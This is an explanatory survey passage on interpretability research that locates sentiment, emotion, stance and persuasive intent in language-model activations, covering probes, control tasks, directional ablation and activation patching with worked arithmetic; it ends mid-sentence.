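# Locating sentiment, stance and persuasive intent inside language models

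## What it means to locate tone, stance or intent in a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Some interpretability researchers study whether a text is positive or negative, which side its writer takes, how the writer worded it, and whether the writer is trying to change the reader's mind. They ask where in the network these properties appear, and whether the network represents them separately from the facts that the text reports.

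A local newspaper might print "The council reduced the library budget by 12 percent" or "The council slashed the library budget by 12 percent." Both sentences report the same cut, but the second sounds like a complaint. A model computes different numbers for them because their words differ. Locating tone means finding a part of that difference that corresponds to the loaded tone, rather than to the particular verb, its rarity, or its faint suggestion that the cut was large.

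### From text to activations

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one (its embedding). A stack of layers then processes these lists in sequence, with each layer computing an updated list for every token position. An activation is the list at one position and one layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 960 activations, not counting the embeddings.

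Almost all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts, the attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head takes information from the activation at one token and adds it to the activation at another, and that it computes which token to take it from separately from what information to move. The MLP works on each position alone. It expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result to the original length.

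Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which all later layers take their input. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation at layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

so it equals the original embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far.

In GPT-type models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations over "The council" are identical in the two sentences about the library budget. At the verb, the activations differ from the start because the tokens differ. The final full stop is the same token in both sentences, so if each verb is a single token, attention heads must have carried any difference there forward from the verb, either directly or through the words between. The full stop is therefore a more informative place to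 look for tone than the verb, although the heads may have carried forward only the identity of the word "slashed" and nothing as general as a tone.

### Directions, projections and AUC

To locate tone in the residual stream, researchers look for a direction, meaning a vector of length 1 that may combine all the coordinates. There is little reason to expect a single coordinate to track tone. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual coordinates have no special standing.

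The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends that way. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Real activations have hundreds or tens of thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. With activation h = (3, 1, −2) and direction u = (0.6, 0, −0.8),

h · u = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + (−2) × (−0.8) = 3.4.

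To remove the component along u, subtract the direction scaled by the projection:

h − (h · u)u = (3, 1, −2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (0.96, 1, 0.72).

The result has zero projection onto u and is unchanged in every direction perpendicular to u. (If u does not have length 1, the projection term needs dividing by the squared length of u.) Researchers call this operation directional ablation when they apply it inside a running model. If u is a direction for sentiment, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) call the projection the "sentiment activation" of a token in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*.

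A projection of 3.4 is meaningful only in comparison with the projections of other texts. A common summary of that comparison is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three loaded sentences project at 3.4, 2.0 and 0.5, and two neutral ones at 1.0 and −1.2. The loaded sentence scores higher in five of the six loaded–neutral pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show what produced that order. If the loaded sentences in a collection are also longer, a direction for sentence length will have a high AUC for "tone". Length is then a confound, a property that varies along with the one under study, so that a classifier may learn it instead.

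### The linear representation hypothesis

This arithmetic is useful only if tone corresponds to a direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts do. As formulated in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the hypothesis is that a concept has a direction such that projecting an activation onto it approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting it influences the model's behaviour to match. The weak version applies to some concepts and the strong version to all of them. The strong version also treats an activation as approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where αᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text.

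The idea that a model represents each concept as a single direction remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings. A single direction can't represent the days of the week, for instance, when they lie around a circle, because a circle needs two dimensions.

Facts and tone might not be separable even if the strong version were true. In the earlier example, h = (3, 1, −2) could be the sum of a tone part, 2 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (1.2, 0, −1.6), and a fact part, (1.8, 1, −0.4). The fact part's projection onto the tone direction is 1.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.4. The measured 3.4 would then be 2 units of tone and 1.4 units of fact, and directional ablation would remove both. It would leave the fact part intact only if that part were at right angles to the tone direction. This may be a general problem, because many researchers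 suspect that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

"The direction for tone" can also refer to different mathematical objects. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a displacement (the difference between two activations), the weights of a classifier, and a term in a sum of features. All three are lists of numbers of the same length, but they are not interchangeable. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, a displacement of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while classifier weights of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. So a direction that measures tone well may not be the right one to add to produce it, and evidence that a direction measures tone is not automatically evidence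 that adding it produces tone, or the reverse.

### Sentiment, stance, style and persuasive intent

The labels need as much care as the geometry. Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is, and emotion is the finer classification into anger, joy, fear and so on. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), which labelled more than 4,000 tweets, asked annotators what kind of language the speaker was using, so that they would judge the language and not whether the events were good or bad for themselves. Sentiment is also distinct from grammatical polarity, which is whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. For example, "The soup was not bad" is negated and mildly positive.

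Stance is the side that a text or speaker takes on a question, and it needs a target. Mohammad and colleagues discuss the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." Its stance is in favour of Bush and against Donald Trump, although it never mentions Trump. The same text can therefore have opposite labels for different targets. Similarly, a tweet in favour of legal abortion is against the pro-life movement. So a researcher who reports a "stance direction" has to say what the stance is about, or show that the direction captures something like agreement in general.

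A text's sentiment can easily differ from its stance. "I love this town and everyone in it, and that's why I'm voting no on the stadium" is warm in tone but opposes the stadium. "The stadium will cost each household $400 a year until 2056" contains no words of praise or blame, but most readers would still guess which side its author is on.

Style is how something is said, as distinct from its content. "Your application was unsuccessful" and "Sorry, you didn't get it" give the same news in different styles. Tone is the part of style that conveys attitude, and "reduced" and "slashed" differ in tone. The boundary between tone and content is not sharp, because near-synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing. A reader told only that a budget was "slashed" will probably imagine a bigger cut than one told that it was "reduced". Researchers who claim to vary tone while holding the facts fixed therefore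 have to justify that claim for their own materials.

Persuasive intent is the aim of changing a reader's belief or action. It and persuasive wording can each occur without the other. A marketing textbook may print "Hurry, last chance!" as an example, with no aim of persuading the reader to buy anything. A salesman may manipulate a customer by saying, calmly and politely, "Most people in your position sign the same day, and there's no need to trouble your family with it." The first half of that sentence could also be a statistician's honest answer to a question about customers. Intent depends on who is speaking and why, so annotators who see only the text label the intent they perceive, which may differ from the speaker's actual intent.

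### Decodable, used, located

When researchers write that a model "encodes" one of these properties, they may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim about where a model represents tone, stance or intent is that the property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. Taken literally, this is almost trivial. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of a representation that assigns every sentence its own integer. In the information-theoretic sense, that integer contains everything about the sentence, including its tone, but it is useless to anyone who wants to read the tone off. Researchers can more usefully ask how easily a given kind of classifier extracts the property, which is why they mostly prefer linear classifiers.

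A stronger claim is that the model uses the property to produce its output. An outside classifier may pick up information that no later layer uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing this directly by removing the property from the activations and measuring the effect on the model's main task. The test can mislead in both directions. If the output stays the same, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If the output changes, the removal may have damaged something else, as with the 1.4 units of fact in the example above.

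The remaining claim is that the property is in a particular place, such as a layer, a token position or an attention head. This can mean the place where a classifier does best or the place where a change has the largest effect on the output, and the two may differ. For example, a classifier might detect the tone of "slashed" at every position after the verb, while the model's next word depends only on the copy at the full stop. Barez and colleagues add that a component with a strong effect may still be only a small part of the mechanism.

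### Whose tone it is

When a customer writes a furious letter and a chat model is about to send a courteous reply, the activation at the last token before the reply may reflect the letter's anger, the reply's courtesy, or both. A classifier that separates angry letters from calm ones at that position could be detecting anger, but it could equally be detecting the coming apology if the model usually answers anger with one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) draws this kind of distinction for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It separates the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming text from any lasting emotional state of the Assistant, the character the model answers as.

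The distinction between intent in a text and intent in the model matters even more for persuasion. When a model processes an advertisement, or writes one because a user asked for it, the aim to persuade is not the model's own. Showing that a model has such an aim requires much stronger evidence than showing that it recognises a sales pitch. The aim would have to appear when nobody requested persuasion and persist when the wording changes. Altering the activations behind it should also change whether the model tries to persuade the reader, not just how pushy the prose is.

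### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have several ways of gathering evidence on these claims:

- Probing trains a simple classifier on frozen activations to see whether a property is decodable.
- Intervention changes the activations (by patching in values from another input, ablating a direction, or steering, which adds a multiple of a direction) and checks whether the output changes.
- Attribution divides an output among the words or components that contributed to it.
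- Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features from a large set, so that a researcher can look for tone without having labelled it beforehand.
- Controlled contrasts compare texts that differ in one property and match in the rest.

Testing whether a model represents facts and tone separately requires controlled contrasts. If a council cut its budget by 12 percent, a researcher can write four versions of the sentence, combining the correct figure or a wrong one with "reduced" or "slashed". If facts and tone are separate, a direction for tone should distinguish the two verbs equally well whether or not the figure is correct, and a direction for truth should distinguish the two figures whichever verb the sentence contains.

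## Reading sentiment and emotion from activations with probes

Probing is the easiest way to look for sentiment inside a model because researchers only have to read the activations, without changing them. Many published claims about which layers represent sentiment or emotion rely on probing.

### From labelled texts to an accuracy curve

A probing study starts with texts that people have labelled. For sentiment, these are mostly film reviews, such as whole reviews from IMDB or single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2. Researchers run each text through the model and save the activations.

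Each text yields many activations, but a probe takes a single list of numbers of fixed length. So researchers pick a layer, then either pick one token or pool all of them. The last token is a natural choice in a GPT-type model, because only that position receives information from the whole text. Mean pooling averages each coordinate over all the tokens, and max pooling keeps each coordinate's largest value. If a two-token text has the activations (3, 1, −2) and (1, −1, 0), the last token gives (1, −1, 0), mean pooling gives (2, 0, −1) and max pooling gives (3, 1, 0).

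The usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies the activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

With w = (0.6, 0, −0.8) and b = −1.4, the activation (3, 1, −2) has w·h = 3.4 and a score of 2.0, so the probe gives it an 88% chance of being positive. An activation with w·h = 0.4 scores −1.0 and gets 27%. Training chooses the w and b that minimise

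−Σ log p(correct label) + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the training texts and the last term discourages large weights. Dividing w by its length gives a direction, and this is one way to obtain a sentiment direction like the one that Tigges and colleagues studied. For several emotions, each emotion gets its own weights and the highest score wins.

The researchers then test the probe on texts they kept out of training. This step is essential because a linear probe has one weight for each entry in the activation. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, and a probe with that many weights can almost always fit 4,000 training texts perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. A probe trained on those random labels would be right about half the time on new texts. The researchers repeat the whole procedure at every layer to get a curve of test accuracy against depth.

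### The sentiment neuron

An early result made sentiment look easy to find. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, rather than a transformer, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no labels for which reviews were positive. The network reads one byte at a time and carries forward a single list of 4,096 numbers, called units.

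They then fitted a logistic regression to the values of the units at the end of each text, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the regression needed surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

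The unit's value also changed within a sentence. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral on its own. When Radford and his co-authors fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment, though the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

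This result doesn't imply that a transformer would have a sentiment neuron. In a recurrent network of this type, gates multiply each unit separately, which gives single units a special status that the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream lack. Training on product reviews probably also helped produce the neuron, since knowing whether a customer is pleased makes the rest of a review much easier to predict. OpenAI reported that the network performed worse on text that was less like a review.

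### Positive and negative reviews in Llama models

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, by Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed layer-by-layer study of sentiment in recent transformers. They probed the chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on IMDB, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, and on the Emotion dataset, which sorts tweets into joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise. They tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of choosing or pooling tokens.

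The best probes on the last token reached about 90% on the reviews, in the middle layers of all three models, and about 70% on the six emotions, in earlier layers. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is most detectable in the middle layers and emotion in the early ones.

The last token was seldom the best choice, however. Joining the mean, maximum and minimum of the activations into one long list often worked better, and this changed the best layer as well as the accuracy. These are the results for the 8B model, which has 32 layers, numbered here from 0:

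| Dataset | Best layer, last token | Accuracy | Best layer, any pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 14 | 95.33% | 3 | 96.05% |
| IMDB | 11 | 92.73% | 4 | 95.79% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 14 | 91.83% | 9 and 14 (tied) | 92.03% |
| Emotion | 4 | 68.85% | 0 | 86.85% |

The phrase "middle layers" fits the last-token results well, but the highest scores on SST-2 and IMDB came from near the start of the model. The 3B model follows the same pattern, with its best review results at layers 3 to 5. In the 16-layer 1B model, the best review results did come from the middle, at layers 8 and 10.

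The peaks aren't sharp either. On SST-2, layer 3 of the 8B model beat the runner-up, layer 14 (95.99%), by one sentence out of 1,821. On IMDB, layer 4 of the 3B model beat layer 14 by one review out of 7,000. Each winner is also the best of a very large number of combinations of layer, pooling and classifier, and the paper lists only a training set and a test set for each dataset. If the test set was used to pick the winners, their scores are slightly too high.

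According to the paper's abstract, probes outperform prompting by up to 14%. But on the three review datasets, the probes beat the best prompts by 20 to 25 percentage points in the 1B model and by only 1 to 3 points in the 8B model. The comparison is also uneven, because the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the prompts contained at most a handful. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the 1B model scored about 50% on all three datasets, no better than guessing. A large gap may therefore mean that a small model is bad at following the instructions, rather than that it has knowledge of sentiment that it fails to use.

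### Emotion

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) used volunteers' descriptions of events that made them feel one of 13 emotions. The descriptions often don't name the feeling. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled "pride". The researchers asked ten models from five families to name the emotion, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

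In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose until about layer 10 of 16 and then levelled off. Accuracy in the other models also levelled off around their middle layers. Changing the wording or format of the prompt did not affect the findings.

The models agreed with the writers' own labels about 40% of the time or a little more, compared with about 50% for human annotators and about 7% for guessing. Tak and colleagues kept only the descriptions on which model and writer agreed, which left at least 2,700 for each model. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but in every example the emotion in the text is also the word the model is about to produce, so a probe at the last token could be reading either.

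In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used mean pooling on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels plus "neutral". They trained a separate logistic regression for each pair of emotions, again only on comments that the model had labelled correctly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average test accuracy was highest at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and at layer 27 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Gemma's average varied less across layers than Mistral's, staying above 90% at every layer, while Mistral's ranged from about 55% to 89%.

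Choi and Weber repeated the analysis on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model with 80 layers. Their main finding for this model concerns how it arranges the emotions. They treated the accuracy of each pairwise probe as a distance, so two emotions that a probe easily tells apart are far from each other. They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map at each layer, then rotated and scaled it to fit human ratings of how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. In 34 of the 80 layers, mostly late ones, the fit was better than expected from randomly shuffled emotion names. About four layers would pass their 5% threshold by chance. The late layers therefore seem to arrange emotions somewhat as people do, but this does not show that emotion is easiest to read there.

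*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), a study of several languages, found no special region for emotion. The study scored individual neurons by taking each neuron's highest activation anywhere in a text and measuring how well it separated one emotion from all the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 75% of the neurons in a layer had an AUC above 0.9 for a given basic emotion. The figure was 98% for sadness but 48% for fear. The overall average was 76% in the first layer and 76.3% in the last, rising and falling in between. Reichman and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion broadly and redundantly.

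They also looked for a small set of directions shared across languages. They took neutral sentences that had been rewritten to express various emotions, averaged the activations over each sentence and extracted the main directions along which the averages differed. The first direction resembled a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and the order of the emotions along it was similar from layer to layer (an average rank correlation of 0.87). They then tested linear probes within this space on eight collections of human writing, which included English tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Average accuracy was between 39% and 47%, depending on the model and on whether the texts were in English. This is better than chance, and the non-English results were about as good as the English ones. But it is far below the near-perfect separation one would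 expect from the neuron scores, and is rather weak support for the "universal emotional subspace" described in the paper's abstract.

### Why the best layer may not be where the model computes sentiment

These studies variously find emotion in the early, middle or later layers, or throughout the model. They used different models, but differences in method could explain much of the disagreement.

A probe reads the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. If layer 6 adds information about sentiment and no later layer cancels it, a probe can also find it at layers 7, 12 and 20. Accuracy may even keep rising after layer 6, because later layers can make the same information easier to separate with a linear boundary. Accuracy can therefore peak well after the layer that added most of the information. When Tak and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy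 in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B rose considerably, so those layers already contained emotional information that the linear probe couldn't extract.

The layer where the curve first rises can also mislead, because it depends on which token the probe reads. Suppose a customer writes "I was furious when the parcel came." The model might represent anger at "furious" by layer 2, but attention heads might not carry it to the full stop until layer 9. A probe on the last token would first find anger at layer 9, while a probe on the average of all the tokens would find it at layer 2. This may be why the best layers in the larger Llama models were earlier when Di Palma and colleagues pooled the whole text.

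In the first few layers, mean pooling is also close to counting words, because the model has not yet mixed much context into each token. The 86.85% on the Emotion dataset at layer 0 may therefore depend largely on words such as "scared" and "joyful". The neurons that separated emotions in the first layer may also depend largely on such words, since a single emotional word can set a neuron's highest activation. The description of the strawberry cobbler has no word for pride, so a model would have to combine several words to infer it, which may well take more layers.

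When a model has to name the emotion in a comment, a probe on a late layer probably reads some of the coming answer along with that emotion. This could also explain late peaks. Choi and Weber examined comments that a model had labelled wrongly, where the emotion in the text differs from the emotion in the answer. The activations lay between the two, slightly closer to the annotators' label in the early layers and slightly closer to the model's wrong answer in the late layers.

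### Has the probe learned something else?

The main objection to probing is that high accuracy may be due more to the probe or the dataset than to the model. The probe may have learned the task from its thousands of labelled examples, using activations that do little more than identify the words. Or it may have learned a confound. For instance, if most reviews of one film are negative, a probe can classify most of them correctly by recognising the film's title.

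#### Control tasks

The best-known reply comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked on grammar rather than sentiment, training probes to tell nouns from verbs and other parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "run" might be category 17 wherever it occurred. No model can have learned these arbitrary categories from ordinary text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. They define the selectivity of a probe as

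selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

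Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe was exploiting this. An accuracy curve for sentiment could peak early for the same reason.

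*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that the best solution to one is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised model, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise its answers needs more bits, even if it ends up equally accurate.

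Barez and colleagues describe the control as assigning random labels to the inputs. When the inputs are whole texts, such as reviews, and a separate coin toss sets each label, a probe can't learn anything from the training reviews that helps with the test reviews. Control accuracy will be about 50% at every layer, and selectivity will just be accuracy minus 50. A useful control for sentiment needs random labels that follow a pattern a probe could learn, such as one coin toss per film, shared by all the reviews of that film. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar for probes that predict a model's success on questions. Since a state's position in the text partly predicts success, one control gives every position a fixed random label and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained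 on the real labels had an AUC 0.284 higher on average than those trained on the shuffled labels.

#### Word counts and new datasets

A bag-of-words baseline classifies a text using only which words it contains, ignoring their order and using no language model. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has done anything beyond recognising words. Such baselines do well on reviews. Radford and colleagues list a 2014 classifier based on sequences of up to three words that scored 91.87% on IMDB, just behind their sentiment neuron. On Yelp reviews, a linear classifier that counted short word sequences scored 95.64%, compared with 95.22% for their whole network.

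The last-token probe on the 1B Llama model scored 90.09% on IMDB, lower than the 2014 classifier, although the comparison is rough because Di Palma and colleagues used a smaller selection of reviews. The best probe on the 8B model scored 95.79%. Its extra accuracy over the 2014 classifier might come from phrases such as "not bad", where the model has to combine words, but measuring the real gain would require a baseline trained on the same reviews.

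The remaining check is to train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another. A probe that relies on film titles will fail on restaurant reviews. Agreement among the three review datasets in the Llama study can't replace this check, because all three are about films, and SST-2 relabels sentences from the same source as Rotten Tomatoes.

Going by the main text of each paper, the studies ran these checks:

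| Study | Random-label control | Word-count baseline | Test on a new kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | No | Yes | In part: the network had seen only Amazon reviews, but each dataset got its own classifier |
| Di Palma and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Tak and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Reichman and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Choi and Weber | Only for the emotion maps | No | No |

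Tak and colleagues did run a control with a different task on similarly structured text, but it tested their interventions and not their probes.

Even a probe that passed all three checks might not have isolated tone. In reviews of all kinds, positive language and a favourable verdict nearly always go together, so a probe trained on film reviews and tested on toaster reviews could succeed by detecting either one. To tell which, researchers would need texts in which the two disagree, such as an affectionate review that advises readers not to buy.

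## Testing by intervention whether a model uses a sentiment direction

Probes cannot show whether a model uses the sentiment they detect, so researchers also intervene on the activations. The most detailed study of this kind for sentiment is still by Tigges and colleagues (2023). They worked with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models only continue a text and are far smaller than today's leading chat models.

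### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues started from a template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled it with two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated", and saved the activation at the adjective. From these activations they computed a sentiment direction in five ways:

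- Mean difference subtracts the average activation of the negative adjectives from that of the positive ones.
- Logistic regression trains a linear probe and takes its weights, scaled to length 1.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the line between the clusters' centres.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) also ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
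- Distributed alignment search tries out a direction by swapping the projections of positive and negative prompts onto it. It measures how far the swap moves the model's next word towards the opposite sentiment, then adjusts the direction in small steps to make this effect larger.

Only alignment search uses the model's output. The other methods work from the activations alone.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the similarities between the five sentiment directions ranged from 0.726 (k-means and alignment search, about 43 degrees apart) to 0.991 (mean difference and logistic regression, about 8 degrees apart). A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the five.

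Tigges and colleagues conclude that the directions found by the five methods are noisy estimates of the same direction. But all five methods used the same few dozen adjectives, so their agreement mainly shows that one large difference separates the two lists of words. Researchers need to test the direction on other texts to tell whether that difference is sentiment.

On ordinary web text, the tokens with the most extreme projections mostly had the expected sentiment. GPT-4's judgment matched the sign of the projection for 78% of them when the direction was found by k-means and 89% when it was found by logistic regression. The projection also changed with context. In "You never fail", the projection at "fail" was negative in the first layers of GPT-2 and became positive a few layers later. Across 27 negated examples, the projection changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases,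 depending on the method. So the direction tracks sentiment rather than grammatical polarity, since "never fail" is negated but positive.

### How to change an activation

Activation patching requires two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the second prompt, replacing some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model now predicts what it predicted for the first prompt, the saved activations carried information that affects the output.

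The usual measure of the effect is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. For a positive review, the difference might be the score for "Positive" minus the score for "Negative". If patching reverses the sign of this difference, the model's answer has flipped.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, cautions that the choice of the second prompt essentially defines the task. Its experiments swapped either the symbol marking the correct answer or the answer's content, and these swaps test different things. Similarly, patching between "great" and "terrible" tests for every difference between the two words.

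The choice of output also limits what an intervention can show. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) patches one layer at a time between positive and negative sentences, but measures sentiment with a linear probe on the final layer. A large effect on that probe shows that the final activations have changed, but not that GPT-2 would write anything different.

Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation, including any facts in it. Directional patching replaces only the projection onto one direction. Take the activation from earlier, (3, 1, −2), with a projection of 3.4 onto u = (0.6, 0, −0.8), and suppose that the activation on the other prompt has a projection of −1.6. The patched activation is

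(3, 1, −2) + (−1.6 − 3.4) × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (0, 1, 2).

Its projection is now −1.6, and nothing has changed at right angles to u.

Directional ablation sets the projection onto the direction to zero, so it needs no second prompt. Steering adds a multiple of the direction as the model generates text. In a demonstration that used only one prompt, Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 as it continued a review that began "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it." As they added larger negative multiples, the continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent.

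### Flipping the verdict on film reviews

The main patching experiment used the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and tested whether directions from the template work on real reviews. Tigges and colleagues took phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, and kept those the model already classified correctly. They made 460 pairs of phrases with equal numbers of tokens. Then they swapped the projections within each pair at one layer and checked the model's answer after "Review Sentiment:".

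In the table below, a shift of 100% means the logit difference moved all the way to its value for the other text in the pair. The results are for the best layer in each case.

| Direction | Shift, template | Answers flipped, template | Shift, real reviews | Answers flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
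| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The 53.5% flip rate is the study's best-known patching result, but it holds only for alignment search; the other methods flipped between 12% and 17% of the answers. This gap overstates the difference between the directions, because an answer flips only when the shift exceeds 50%. Suppose the logit difference is +2 for a positive review and −2 for its negative partner. A shift of 47% lowers +2 to 0.12, almost enough to flip the answer. A shift of 27.5% lowers it to 0.9, so the answer stays the same even though the logit difference has fallen by more than half. The shifts are therefore a better measure of each direction's effect, and all five directions produced far larger shifts than a random direction did.

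On real reviews, Tigges and colleagues got the best results with directions they extracted and applied at a layer near the middle of the model. If the directions only identified positive and negative words, the first layer should have worked just as well.

### Removing the direction

Tigges and colleagues ran the ablation experiment on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They chose film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the direction found by alignment search at every token and every layer. Accuracy fell to 62%, and the average logit difference fell by 71%. Removing random directions changed both by less than 1%.

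The paper's abstract reports this as a loss of 76% of above-chance accuracy. Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so the model started 50 points above chance and lost 38 of them (38/50 = 76%). When the researchers removed the direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, which the abstract reports as a 36% loss (18/50).

According to the abstract, the commas account for "nearly half" of the total effect. Removing the direction at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 38 when the researchers removed it everywhere. The commas account for only about a quarter of the effect on the logit difference, which fell by 18% when the direction was removed at commas and by 71% when it was removed everywhere. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes, so neither share is obviously the right one. But even a quarter is a lot for a punctuation mark, particularly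 as the researchers did not deliberately choose reviews with commas at the ends of emotional phrases.

They also replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average activation for commas, which removes everything specific to the review at those positions. Accuracy fell by 19 points, about the same as when they removed only the sentiment direction. For this task, most of what the model used at the commas therefore seems to lie along that direction.

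### Sentiment at commas, full stops and names

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so attention heads must have moved any sentiment information stored there from earlier words. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation. They studied it further with short stories about two people. One story begins "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", then says that Mary loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The model has to connect the right preference to the right person to choose between "excited" and "nervous".

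In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, several important heads carried information from the comma after "John hates parties" to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads carried it from those two words to the end of the prompt. So the second "John" also stored information about how John feels about parties.

To compare the comma with the phrase before it, the researchers swapped "hates" and "loves" and patched different parts of the result into the original story. They froze the attention patterns, meaning that each head kept taking information from the same positions in the same proportions. Otherwise the heads could have avoided the patched commas. What they patched was the information that the heads take from each position:

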